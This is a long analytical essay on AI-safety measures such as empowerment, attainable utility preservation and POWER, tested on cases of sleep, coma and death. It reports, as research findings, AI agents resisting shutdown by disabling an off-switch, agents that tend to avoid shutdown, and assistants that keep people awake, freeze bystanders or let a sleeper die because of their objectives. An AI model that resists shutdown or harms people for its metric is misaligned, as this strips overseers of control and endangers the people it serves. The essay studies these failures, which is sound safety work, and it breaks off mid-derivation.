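A goal prior is a weighted set of possible goals built into a measure without asking the person what they want. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, uses a distribution of rewards as its goal prior, and Heitzig and Potham's measure uses a set of goals in a similar way. The philosopher John Rawls's list of primary goods, which includes income, basic liberties and the social bases of self-respect, is an earlier, related idea. Sen quotes Rawls's description of these goods as "things it is supposed a rational man wants whatever else he wants". Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. For example, two people may own identical bicycles, but one may be unable to ride because of a disability. Empowerment avoids this particular problem because it measures the states a person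 can reach instead of the goods they hold.

Sen also gives an example of using statistics about what people generally want. In 1984, South Africa had about seven times the income per head of Sri Lanka or China, but life expectancy there was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. He treated these figures as evidence about people's freedom to live long, although they record only how long people did live. He argued that this was legitimate because people who can live longer typically choose to, so the inference doesn't require knowing what any particular South African wanted.

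A list of states contains no wants, but it isn't neutral, because someone has to decide which differences make two states distinct. Suppose a person can reach only one outcome, a house with eight identical bedrooms. If the designer counts sleeping in each bedroom as a separate outcome, and the person can choose among them, their score rises from 0 to 3 bits. Dividing each of the four towns in the common example into eight outcomes also adds 3 bits, raising the score from 2 to 5. Dividing only one town gives 11 outcomes instead of 4, which raises the score only to log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

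Separating outcomes by how many raindrops will fall on a town adds nothing to a person's count of options, since the person can't control the rain. But people can control many differences that hardly matter to them. Listing these as separate outcomes works like a prior over goals that gives extra weight to whatever the designer described in most detail.

### Ranking sleep above death

Ranking sleep above death depends much less than most other comparisons on how finely the designer divides the states. If the sleeper from the common example falls asleep at midnight, by noon they could have settled in any of the four towns, still be undecided, or be dead. A person who is already dead can only be dead. The sleeper's menu therefore contains everything on the dead person's menu and more, so the ranking only requires comparing a menu with part of itself. This is the only comparison that still holds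 when the designer permits every possible preference, and it needs neither weights nor a count. Dividing the towns or the ways of dying more finely doesn't reverse the ranking, provided that nobody gives the dead person a choice among them.

Death belongs among the sleeper's options because, as Sen noted, a living person can ordinarily end their life, whereas someone with a fatal illness can't necessarily choose to survive it.

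The comparison assumes that the extra options could be worth having. In Kreps's formula, a longer menu is strictly better only if, under some possible taste, one of the added options is better than everything already on the menu. Here, it is enough that a person might prefer life in one of the four towns to being dead. Gustafsson proposes a similarly modest condition in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. If freedom of choice is valuable in itself, a menu offers some of that value when rational people may differ about which option is best. The sleeper's menu meets this condition even if nobody knows which town they like, while the dead person's menu fails it because it has only one option.

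The relevant difference between the sleeper and the dead person is therefore that the sleeper will choose again. Waking up is not enough, because someone who wakes conscious but permanently unable to affect anything, even whether they live, has a menu of one option, as does a dead person. Neither menu contains the other, and counting options gives both a score of zero. Ranking this person's life above or below death therefore requires a judgement about what that life is worth.

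A small risk of dying overnight doesn't change the ranking either. A sleeper with a 99.99 per cent chance of waking will very probably have the longer menu, and otherwise ends up no worse off than someone already dead.

### Pricing a night's sleep

An assistant more often has to decide whether to wake someone because of a faint smell of smoke, or whether to let them sleep through a deadline. It rarely has to choose between a person's sleep and their certain death. A ranking of menus isn't enough to make the more common decisions, because it doesn't measure how much better one menu is than another.

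The order does help with one comparison. If the list of outcomes records the hour at which a person settles in a town, someone who is awake has all the sleeper's options and can also settle tonight. Being awake therefore ranks above being asleep, which ranks above being dead. But suppose sleeping tonight would keep all four towns open, while staying awake would mean losing one of them for good. Staying awake would let the person settle in one of the other three towns tonight, but sleeping would let them settle in the fourth tomorrow. Neither set of options contains the other, so the assistant needs a way to weigh the chance to settle tonight against the loss of a town.

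A count and a discount factor can compare a temporary loss of options with a permanent one, but only after the designer has decided how to divide the outcomes. With four undivided towns and γ = 0.99 per hour, eight hours of sleep lowers the value of the person's options by about 0.15 bits. Losing a town lowers it by log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.42 bits, so the assistant would let the person sleep. If the designer divides one town into eight neighbourhoods, the full set of options is worth 3.46 bits, and a night's sleep reduces that by 0.27. Losing the divided town would reduce it by 1.87 bits, but losing one of the others would reduce it by only 0.14. The assistant would now permanently give up any one of the three undivided towns to avoid a single night's sleep, although nothing about the person or the towns has changed.

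A shared goal prior would fix the weights of the towns, so dividing a town would change nothing as long as its parts shared its original weight. It would not fix the discount factor, which is also a judgement about what people want. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, Krishna and Sadowski extended Kreps's model to repeated decisions, such as how much to save, and showed that a person's discount factor and expectations about how their tastes will change can be uniquely recovered from their behaviour. These findings would describe one person, but averaging them over many people would give a statistic about what people generally want, which an assistant could use without asking its user. Even that average might penalise sleep by the wrong amount, because a person's willingness to wait for money shows little about how much they mind being unconscious until morning, and most people actively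 want to sleep.

Part of the harm of going without sleep can be measured without knowing what a person wants. Someone who doesn't sleep will be able to do less tomorrow, so they will have fewer options in a model that includes tiredness. The assistant would then have a reason to let them sleep, even though it counts the hours asleep as a loss. The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead options are counted, since the benefit of a night's sleep comes only after the night is over.

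## Longer horizons and lifetime totals, 2005 to 2024

Researchers have extended empowerment into the future in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first lengthens the horizon, so that a single score covers what a person could bring about with a series of actions. The second scores each hour separately and adds up the results. Both can rank a sleeping person above a dead one, but they value the hours spent asleep very differently.

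### Scoring a series of actions

Klyubin and colleagues already allowed for several actions in a row in 2005. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives a plain definition of the resulting measure, n-step empowerment. The agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance and carries it out without looking, so the calculation can treat the sequence as one large action. The channel runs from the sequence to the state n steps later:

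Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

Momentary empowerment is the case where n is 1. In a deterministic world, the score is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after exactly n steps.

For the eight-hour sleeper, the first eight actions do nothing. After eight steps, the only possible state is "awake and undecided", so the score is still log₂ 1 = 0. The ninth action chooses a town, so with n = 9 the sleeper can reach four states and scores 2 bits, the same as someone who is awake now. A dead person can reach only one state, however long the sequence. The table adds a patient who will wake from a coma after 30 days, or 720 hours.

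| Horizon | Awake | Asleep for 8 hours | In a coma for 30 days | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 8 hours | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 9 hours | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 24 hours | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 721 hours | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) includes a small example in which an absorbing state behaves in the same way. The agent has two actions and three states, including the absorbing one. From the absorbing state, the effective number of outcomes the agent can choose between is 1 at every horizon from one step to five, which means zero empowerment. From one of the other states the number is always 2, although many of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in the absorbing state. Those sequences don't lower the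 score, because it depends on the best way of using the actions. By the same reasoning, a person on a narrow ledge keeps a full score as long as they could walk along it safely, even if most ways of moving their feet would kill them.

An incapacity that ends before the horizon does not lower an n-step score, but a longer one lowers it to zero, the same as death. With a 24-hour horizon, 23 hours of unconsciousness leave the score unchanged, while 24 hours reduce it from 2 bits to zero. Suppose a patient will be unconscious for 30 hours and carbon monoxide starts to fill the room. The patient scores zero for the first seven hours, and for most of that time the greedy assistant has no reason to open the window. A longer horizon would protect this patient, but not someone in a coma that outlasts the new horizon.

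The horizon can also be too long. If people can undo most of what they do, they can eventually get from almost any state to almost any other. Someone locked in a room until next week then scores about the same as someone who is free, so the assistant has little reason to unlock the door. If the model includes ageing and has a single dead state, people alive today also score zero at a horizon of 150 years, because they will all be in that state by then, whatever they do.

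### Objections to a fixed horizon

Long horizons take so much computation that designers tend to choose short ones. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of actions, and each added step multiplies their number by the number of available actions. With four available actions and one-hour steps, there are 262,144 sequences for a nine-hour horizon and about 280 trillion for a full day. In a deterministic world, it's enough to count reachable states instead. Jung and colleagues typically used three or five steps in their experiments. If each step were an hour, a three-step horizon would end before a person woke from a night's sleep.

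Turner and colleagues object to n-step empowerment on other grounds, in an appendix that compares it with their own measure. They call the choice of n arbitrary and note that it doesn't account for the agent's discount factor. Letting n grow without limit doesn't solve the problem, because the score may never settle on a value. In one of their examples, it keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even.

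The same thing could happen to a person with a strict routine. A care-home resident might choose one of four activities each day and always be back asleep in the same bed by midnight, with nothing changed by the choice. Measured from midnight, the resident scores 2 bits at a horizon of 12 hours, 0 at 24, 2 at 36 and 0 at 48. The 24-hour score is the same as a corpse's because the count takes place while the resident is asleep. The example is artificial, because real activities leave memories, but it shows that sleep at the end of the horizon can lower the score as much as sleep at the start.

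Turner and colleagues also object that the score depends only on the final state. They describe two starting points with equal n-step empowerment at every n, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. A person who can choose both today's lunch and tomorrow's dinner has more control than one whose choice of lunch also determines the dinner, but counting possible dinners doesn't capture the difference.

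Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could instead measure the channel from an agent's actions to the whole trajectory of states, with the agent following a fixed rule that gives one action for each state. This version doesn't require choosing a horizon. The care-home resident would score 2 bits, because each activity produces a different trajectory. The eight-hour sleeper would also score 2 bits, and the dead person would still score zero. But someone who will wake from a ten-year coma to the same four towns would score 2 bits as well, so this version does not lower the score for lost time. Turner and colleagues mention it only in passing and prefer POWER, which averages how well the agent could do over many reward functions.

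*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a random one. At each step, the look-ahead stops with probability 1 − γ, so the discount factor γ sets how far ahead it usually reaches. The paper also replaces fixed sequences of actions with skills, which are ways of behaving that can respond to events. The score is the largest amount of information that the choice of skill can convey about the state where the look-ahead stops.

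In the common example, the sleeper's choice counts only if the look-ahead lasts at least nine steps, which happens with probability γ⁹. The sleeper's score is therefore 2γ⁹, or about 1.83 bits at γ = 0.99, compared with 2γ, or 1.98 bits, for the person who is awake. The dead person scores zero. Because there is no longer a cut-off, anyone who will eventually wake to a choice scores more than the dead, however long the wait.

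The margin can be tiny, though. At γ = 0.99 per hour, a week's coma leaves 0.37 bits and a 30-day coma about 0.001. At γ = 0.9999, the 30-day patient keeps 1.86 bits and a night's sleep barely lowers the score, which seems closer to what most people would accept. A ten-year coma still reduces the score to about 0.0003 bits. An assistant that used this score would nearly always sacrifice that patient's life to spare someone else a minor inconvenience.

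### Adding up the hours

The other repair keeps a separate score for each hour and adds the scores over time. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses an objective of this type, which it calls effective empowerment:

Total = expected value of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that time, and s⁺ is a state at a random later time, with γ again setting how much later. Each term measures how much the current action alone affects the future. The assistant tries to maximise the whole sum, so it has a reason to do things now that will give the person more influence later.

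The sleeper's first term is zero however far ahead the assistant looks, because nothing they do at midnight affects any later state. They score only because the sum also includes the hour when they wake. Suppose the person is equally likely to choose each town, and the random delay is at least one step. A person who is awake scores 2 bits in the first hour and nothing afterwards. The sleeper scores nothing for eight hours and then 2 bits, which discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces to 1.85. The dead person's total is zero. If the assistant can open the window to let out the carbon monoxide, it now will, because the sum includes the person's waking hours.

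These terms use the person's actual behaviour, whereas the original measure, which Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment, uses the best possible way of choosing actions. A person who is certain to choose one particular town has zero effective empowerment, although all four towns are open to them. If they choose their favourite with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, they score 1.36 bits. Someone awake with firm plans can therefore score lower than a sleeper who hasn't decided.

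Using actual behaviour also weakens the claim that the method needs no information about preferences. The assistant doesn't infer a reward, but how a person acts reflects what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the objective's focus on the states people desire, rather than all states, as an advantage. When a person is asleep, the assistant has to predict what they will do after waking, presumably from what they did on earlier days.

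A designer could avoid this by adding up potential empowerment instead, as Ji and colleagues do in one of their definitions. The total then favours putting off decisions, as the latent-capacity score did. Someone who leaves the choice of town open for ten hours keeps at least 2 bits each hour, for a discounted total of about 19 bits, while someone who decides at once gets 2 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges this risk with the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, but nothing in its objective stops an assistant from obstructing the decision to have a child.

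### When a total allows sleep

In a lifetime total, an hour of sleep and an hour of death both contribute zero. Sleep ranks higher only because of the hours that follow it, so for someone who will never wake, it rightly ranks no higher than death. But the assistant also treats sleep as a loss, acceptable only if it allows or restores enough capacity later.

Suppose that every waking hour brings a person a new choice among four options, worth 2 bits, and consider the 24 hours from bedtime. If the person sleeps for eight hours and is then awake for 16, the total without discounting is 32 bits. If they stay up, they get 16 bits overnight but are tired for the next 16 hours. The two plans tie if tiredness halves the score to 1 bit an hour, which means two options instead of four. If tiredness only reduces the score to 1.5 bits an hour, staying up gives 40 bits, and the assistant has a reason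 to keep them awake.

Real people function worse with each night of sleep they miss, so over several days the total would be highest with some sleep, but only the smallest amount that kept their options from shrinking too much. A pleasant but unnecessary nap would count as a pure loss. Discounting adds to the problem because the loss from sleep comes before the benefit. In a model that leaves out tiredness, as the four-town example does, sleep has no benefit, so the assistant will allow it only when it can't prevent it or when something else is at stake.

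### Why an average can favour death

Dividing the total by the number of hours makes long and short lives easier to compare, but the result depends on which hours the designer counts.

If someone is awake for 30 hours at 2 bits an hour and then dies, their total is 60 bits and their average is 2 bits per hour lived. If the assistant instead saves them, and they sleep for eight hours and are awake for another eight before dying, their total rises to 76 bits but their average falls to 76 ÷ 46, or 1.65.

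| | Dies after 30 waking hours | Also sleeps for 8 hours and wakes for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 bits | 76 bits |
| Average per hour lived | 2.00 bits | 1.65 bits |
| Average over 46 hours, with dead hours as zero | 1.30 bits | 1.65 bits |

An assistant that maximised the average over hours lived would have a reason to let this person die at bedtime. The same problem arises for someone who always sleeps eight hours in 24. Their long-run average is 1.33 bits, but whatever day they die, their average is higher if they die just before going to sleep than just after waking up.

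Counting dead hours as zero removes the incentive. If both lives are averaged over the same 46 hours, the longer one scores higher, because dividing two totals by the same number doesn't change their order. Adding hours to a life never lowers its total, because no hour has a negative score. Discounting makes later hours count for less but doesn't change this.

The word "average" can mean several things here. Salge and colleagues define an agent's average empowerment as the mean over all possible states of its environment, weighted by their probability, and discuss using it to compare organisms. Death lowers that average only if the states include being dead. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use "rollout-averaged empowerment", a discounted total averaged over the different ways that events might turn out. Their simulated episodes all have the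 same length, so a shorter life doesn't raise the score. A designer who stopped the simulation at death and compared mean scores per step would make the mistake in the table.

### Theorems about reward and their assumptions about death

A high total would be a better target if it guaranteed that people could get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a result of this kind. It assumes that the person has some reward function, which the assistant doesn't know, and that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, with a number β describing how strongly they favour the better ones. If 𝓔 is effective empowerment and J is the person's average reward over all the reward functions they might have, then for γ close enough to 1,

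√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof needs a goal prior, in this case one that spreads the possible rewards evenly over all states. It also needs a condition called ergodicity, which the paper explains as the person being able to reach any state, given unlimited time.

Death breaks this condition, because a dead person can't reach any other state. Requiring only that a living person can reach every state, including death, would not be enough, because the proof also relies on the distant future becoming independent of where the person is now and what they do. If everyone eventually dies, the distant future is death, and the result can't help us work out how to avoid it. The four-town example also breaks the condition, since nobody leaves a town they have settled in.

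According to the paper, the condition holds automatically if the world resets to a starting state drawn at random from all possible states. Many video games work roughly like this, with the player returning after each death. Death in such a world is a temporary incapacity, so a theorem about such worlds can't show that the measure distinguishes sleep from permanent death.

Ji and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't assume ergodicity. They give each state an independent random reward with a mean of zero, and let the agent choose the skill best suited to those rewards. The agent's average reward is then at least about half the information that its choice of skill conveys, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). At γ = 0.99, the bound for the common example is about 0.68 for the awake person and 0.63 for the sleeper. The dead person has only one possible future, so their average reward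 is exactly zero.

This puts the three people in the right order, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a higher score means better prospects. Ji and colleagues give a case in which an agent can choose reliably between two outcomes or less reliably among three. The two-way choice has more empowerment, but the three-way choice gives a higher average reward. They also show that empowerment can be arbitrarily large yet almost useless for getting rewards, if the rewards depend on differences that the agent can't control.

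A poisoned person who can choose which of eight rooms to die in has 3 bits of empowerment. Under the theorem, these 3 bits give them a good average reward as long as rewards are random, so that the difference between rooms is as likely to matter as any other difference in outcome. If they care only about surviving, the choice of room has no value to them.

### Experiments with assistants

The first experiments that used empowerment to assist real people did not calculate it exactly. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained an assistant on an ordinary task reward plus a chosen weight times the person's empowerment over a series of actions. The assistant maximised the discounted sum of this reward, so the method combined a longer horizon with a total over time.

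They first tested it on a grid where a simulated person tried to walk to a goal and the assistant could move heavy blocks out of the way. In one version, blocks surrounded the person. This person resembles the sedated patient, since their own movements achieve nothing until the assistant acts. The empowerment assistant got them to the goal in all 100 trials, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, treating every cell as a candidate, succeeded in only half the trials, though its successes took an average of 2.27 steps. When it had only two candidates, including the correct goal, it also succeeded every time.

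The goal-inference assistant failed when it moved a block onto the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where they wanted to go. An unconscious person gives even less evidence, so this result supports using a measure that doesn't depend on such evidence. The result doesn't show how the measure treats death, because the person on the grid was never in danger.

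Computing empowerment exactly was too slow for experiments with people, so Du and colleagues approximated it. Their method simulates several random series of actions from the current state and measures how widely the final states vary. Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. An automatic copilot helped them but couldn't see the site. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included the empowerment term and 17 per cent when it didn't. Players also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier.

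The weight on empowerment had to be small, because when it was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which could prevent landing. A landed craft can't go anywhere else, so landing uses up options, as settling in a town does.

For people who might be unconscious, variance is a poor substitute for empowerment, because it doesn't distinguish the effects of a person's actions from chance. Du and colleagues say that their approximation assumes the noise is low and similar everywhere. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of surviving and can do nothing to change it. If the state is 1 for alive and 0 for dead, its variance is 0.25, the highest possible, whereas the variance for a patient who is certain to survive is zero. An assistant that maximised this part of the score would prefer the 50% chance of death to certain survival.

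The approximation can also make an unconscious person look capable. In Lunar Lander, the player and the copilot control the same craft, and the score is based on random simulations of where that craft could go. If the player fell asleep, the craft could still reach all the same places, so the score wouldn't fall. Du and colleagues tested a simulated pilot that never acted. It never landed alone, but landed 5.9 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 9.7 per cent with the empowerment copilot. The improvement shows that the empowerment copilot could fly a little better by itself, not that it had protected the pilot's ability to act.

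*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents ESR, a method meant to make empowerment work in more complicated settings. ESR trains neural networks to estimate how much a person's action changes the likelihood of later states. On the block-moving grid with two blocks, ESR and AvE, the method from Du and colleagues, eventually did about equally well. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game for two players. A program trained to imitate recorded human play stood in for the human.

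| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In a further comparison on the grid, an assistant that considered only the next step's empowerment did far worse than one that also counted later steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. This supports using a total rather than the greedy procedure even when nobody is asleep. But the simulated people could act throughout these tests, so the scores don't show whether an assistant using ESR would look after someone who couldn't.

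Of these experiments, the closest to temporary incapacity uses Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds that Yang and colleagues built to study harm to bystanders. Each world contains a user, an assistant that serves only the user, and a bystander with their own goals. In one condition, the assistant can freeze the bystander for three time steps. The researchers generated 100 layouts for this condition and checked whether the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

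That happened in 27 per cent of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 96 per cent when it tried to infer and serve the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. The bystander's score was not part of its objective, so its better record doesn't reflect concern for the bystander.

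The experiment's empowerment measure would give a newly frozen bystander a score of zero. Its horizon is three steps, exactly as long as the freeze lasts. A longer horizon wouldn't change the score, because the calculation varies only the first action and makes all the later ones random, and a frozen person's first action does nothing. To count what the bystander could do after thawing, the calculation would have to vary the later actions too.

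Summing empowerment over the whole episode gives a more sensible measure of a single freeze. An episode lasts 50 steps, so a bystander frozen once loses about three steps' worth of empowerment, or roughly 6 per cent of the total if every step counts equally. Nothing in these worlds kills the bystander, so the experiment doesn't compare freezing with death. But an assistant that renewed the freeze every three steps until the end of the episode would reduce the bystander's total by exactly as much as killing them at the start.

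## Attainable utility and POWER, 2018 to 2021

Empowerment counts the futures that a person can choose between, whatever those futures are good for. Another group of measures is based on how well an agent could achieve each goal in a list of possible goals, starting from its present state. This is the agent's attainable utility for that goal. Death reduces it to zero for any goal that requires being alive, while sleep reduces it only slightly because the sleeper can still achieve the same things later.

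The idea comes from research on side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path, and no designer can list everything the robot shouldn't damage. A general penalty for damage would make such a list unnecessary.

### Penalties for lost ability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, based such a penalty on the states an agent can still get to. In a deterministic world, a state that takes N steps to reach has a reachability of γᴺ, and a state that is out of reach has a reachability of zero. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, R, over all states x, compared with a baseline state s′ that describes how things would otherwise have been:

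Penalty = average over x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

A world with two vases has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four states when both vases are intact. Once it breaks one vase, it can never again reach two of the four, so the penalty without discounting is 1/2. Breaking both vases raises the penalty to 3/4. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

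Without discounting, relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes. Applied to a person, that version would not penalise a ten-year coma if the person woke up with every state still available.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that empowerment can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and supplies another. Someone who loses one of the four towns and gains a different one has 2 bits of empowerment before and after, but relative reachability counts the lost town as a loss.

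Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals, each described by its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a now and acted perfectly afterwards. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

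The designer usually divides this penalty by the total for doing nothing, Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight, λ, and then subtracts the result from the task reward.

In the experiments, an agent moved around small grids with random reward functions as its goals. Even with just five of these goals, it avoided pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner or bumping into a person who was pacing back and forth. Turner and colleagues explain that an action that ruins one plan tends to ruin many others, so an agent that stays able to pursue random goals probably stays able to pursue the right one.

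The experiments also contained a rough equivalent of death. Reaching the target ended the episode, and the agent could pursue nothing afterward. All its attainable utilities therefore fell to zero, which made the scaled penalty exactly λ. The reward for finishing was 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

### Whose abilities count

Both penalties protect the robot's own abilities. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Turner that a broken vase is bad because of what its owner can no longer do with it. Turner replied that the robot's abilities are much easier to calculate, because the designer knows which actions it can take. He added that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want.

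That argument doesn't help someone who is unconscious. A robot that keeps its owner sedated but could wake them at any moment has lost none of its own options. In the grid experiment, the agent protected both the pacing person and the crate because removing either would have put some states of the world out of its reach.

A designer can instead calculate the penalty from the person's attainable utilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) moves towards this by using value functions that may belong to other agents with different abilities. A related condition, non-obstruction, requires that switching an AI system on leave a person no worse at pursuing any goal in a given set than they would be with it off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses this condition alongside several other proposals for keeping people in charge of AI systems.

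In the common example, suppose there are four goals, one for each town, and each gives a reward of 1 for every hour spent in its town. A person who is awake can be in any town an hour from now, so at γ = 0.99 the attainable utility for each goal is γ/(1 − γ), or 99. If the assistant gives the person an eight-hour anaesthetic, the attainable utility falls by 7.7 per cent to γ⁹/(1 − γ), or 91.4. If the assistant kills the person, it falls by 100 per cent.

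The loss is 7.7 per cent for all four towns, so the assistant doesn't need to know which one the person would choose. This holds only for goals that can wait. Someone who wants to see tonight's eclipse would miss it under anaesthetic and lose the full value of that goal, so the average loss depends on how many goals with deadlines the designer includes.

The assistant will accept these penalties if the task's reward is large enough. In the grid experiments, λ was 0.67 by default, so killing someone would carry a penalty of 0.67, and a task worth 1 would outweigh it. Raising λ increases the penalties for killing and anaesthesia in the same proportion. At γ = 0.99, thirteen eight-hour anaesthetics carry about the same total penalty as one death, so a λ high enough to rule out killing could also rule out useful operations. At γ = 0.9999, it takes about 1,250 anaesthetics to match one death,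 which leaves more room for a λ that rules out killing but allows useful operations.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system is running, and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run. This limit is more useful for harms like broken vases than for deaths. Turner told Filan that he had become less hopeful about using such penalties on very capable systems, partly because competition would push developers to allow their systems too much impact.

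### Comparing with doing nothing

The penalty also depends on the baseline, the situation with which the designer compares the result of an action. Krakovna and colleagues tested three.

A penalty based on the starting state counts every later change, whoever caused it. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish towards a hungry person, and the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. An assistant switched on at noon would have a similar reason to keep its user from going to sleep that night.

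If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has no reason to interfere with the sushi, but it may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. It then put the vase back, because every moment with an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Filan's version of this problem is an AI system that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have.

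Both groups of researchers preferred a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Sleep that would happen whether or not the assistant acts therefore incurs no penalty. An assistant with this penalty, unlike the greedy empowerment assistant, has no reason to keep people up at bedtime.

The table gives the person's attainable utility for each town in five cases, and every penalty as a share of the 99 that an awake person has.

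| Case | If the assistant does nothing | If it acts | Penalty on any change | Penalty on losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person to fall asleep | 91.4 | 91.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps the person awake at bedtime | 91.4 | 99 | 7.7% | 0% |
| Gives an eight-hour anaesthetic | 99 | 91.4 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Kills someone who is awake | 99 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Saves a sleeper from carbon monoxide | 0 | 91.4 | 92.3% | 0% |

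The last row shows a serious fault in penalising changes in both directions. If the assistant does nothing, the sleeper dies, so opening the window is a large change and carries a large penalty. Saving the sleeper carries exactly the same penalty as killing them would on a night without carbon monoxide. The usual scaling makes this worse, because it would divide by the total for doing nothing, which is zero.

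Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise gains as well as losses, but that reason applies only to the robot's abilities. Suppose the robot will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch lets the robot do far more than it could if it did nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In their experiments, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent penalised for both gains and losses let the shutdown happen. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference when they used the never-acted baseline with discounting.

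The penalty on gains in attainable utility is meant to make a robot accept being switched off. Nobody wants a person to accept dying of carbon monoxide poisoning, so when the attainable utilities belong to the person, designers can drop that penalty and the robot isn't penalised for a rescue. They still need a separate way to stop the robot from resisting shutdown, since a helpful robot could reason that its owner can do more while it is switched on. One solution would be to penalise both gains and losses in the robot's abilities, but only losses in the person's.

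Even without a penalty on rescue, the agent needs a reason to carry it out, either from the task reward or from an objective that values the person's abilities directly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of objective to the agent's own abilities, rewarding the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks. To prevent interference, it excludes tasks that wouldn't be achievable by default. If a person would die by default, this filter would remove every task that requires them to be alive, along with the reward for saving them.

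Doing nothing can also be too low a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so spilling the passenger's coffee never counts as damage. Likewise, if a patient will die without surgery, their attainable utility under the baseline is zero. The assistant then receives no larger penalty for a careless operation that leaves them in a coma for ten years than for a careful one from which they wake by evening.

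The stepwise baseline has a further weakness in anaesthesia. Once the assistant has given the drug, the patient's unconsciousness is part of the baseline. If the patient later stops breathing and would die without help, the assistant is not penalised for doing nothing. Filan raised a similar case, in which an agent opens a door and then has no reason to close it before the wind breaks a vase. Both groups of researchers reduce the problem by simulating several steps of inaction after each action and comparing the results. This would penalise the assistant for a death it could foresee when it gave the drug, but it still wouldn't make the assistant watch the patient.

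### From a penalty to a score

A penalty only compares two courses of action. To measure how much power a sleeping person has, a designer needs a score for each state. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues average attainable utility over a distribution of reward functions and call the result POWER. They studied AI agents and showed that in many environments, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They did not propose that an assistant should raise a person's POWER.

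The definition is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent could collect from state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single-step reward.

The simplest distribution gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A dead person stays in one state forever, so their POWER is the average reward for a single state, which is 0.5. A person who is awake can settle in whichever of the four towns has the highest reward. The largest of k such rewards averages k/(k + 1), so with four towns POWER is 0.8.

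The sleeper passes through eight states in which they have no choice, seven of them asleep and one awake but undecided. Each is worth 0.5 on average. After that comes the best of the four towns, worth 0.8 an hour. With discounting, the first eight hours have a total weight of 1 − γ⁸ and everything later has a weight of γ⁸, so

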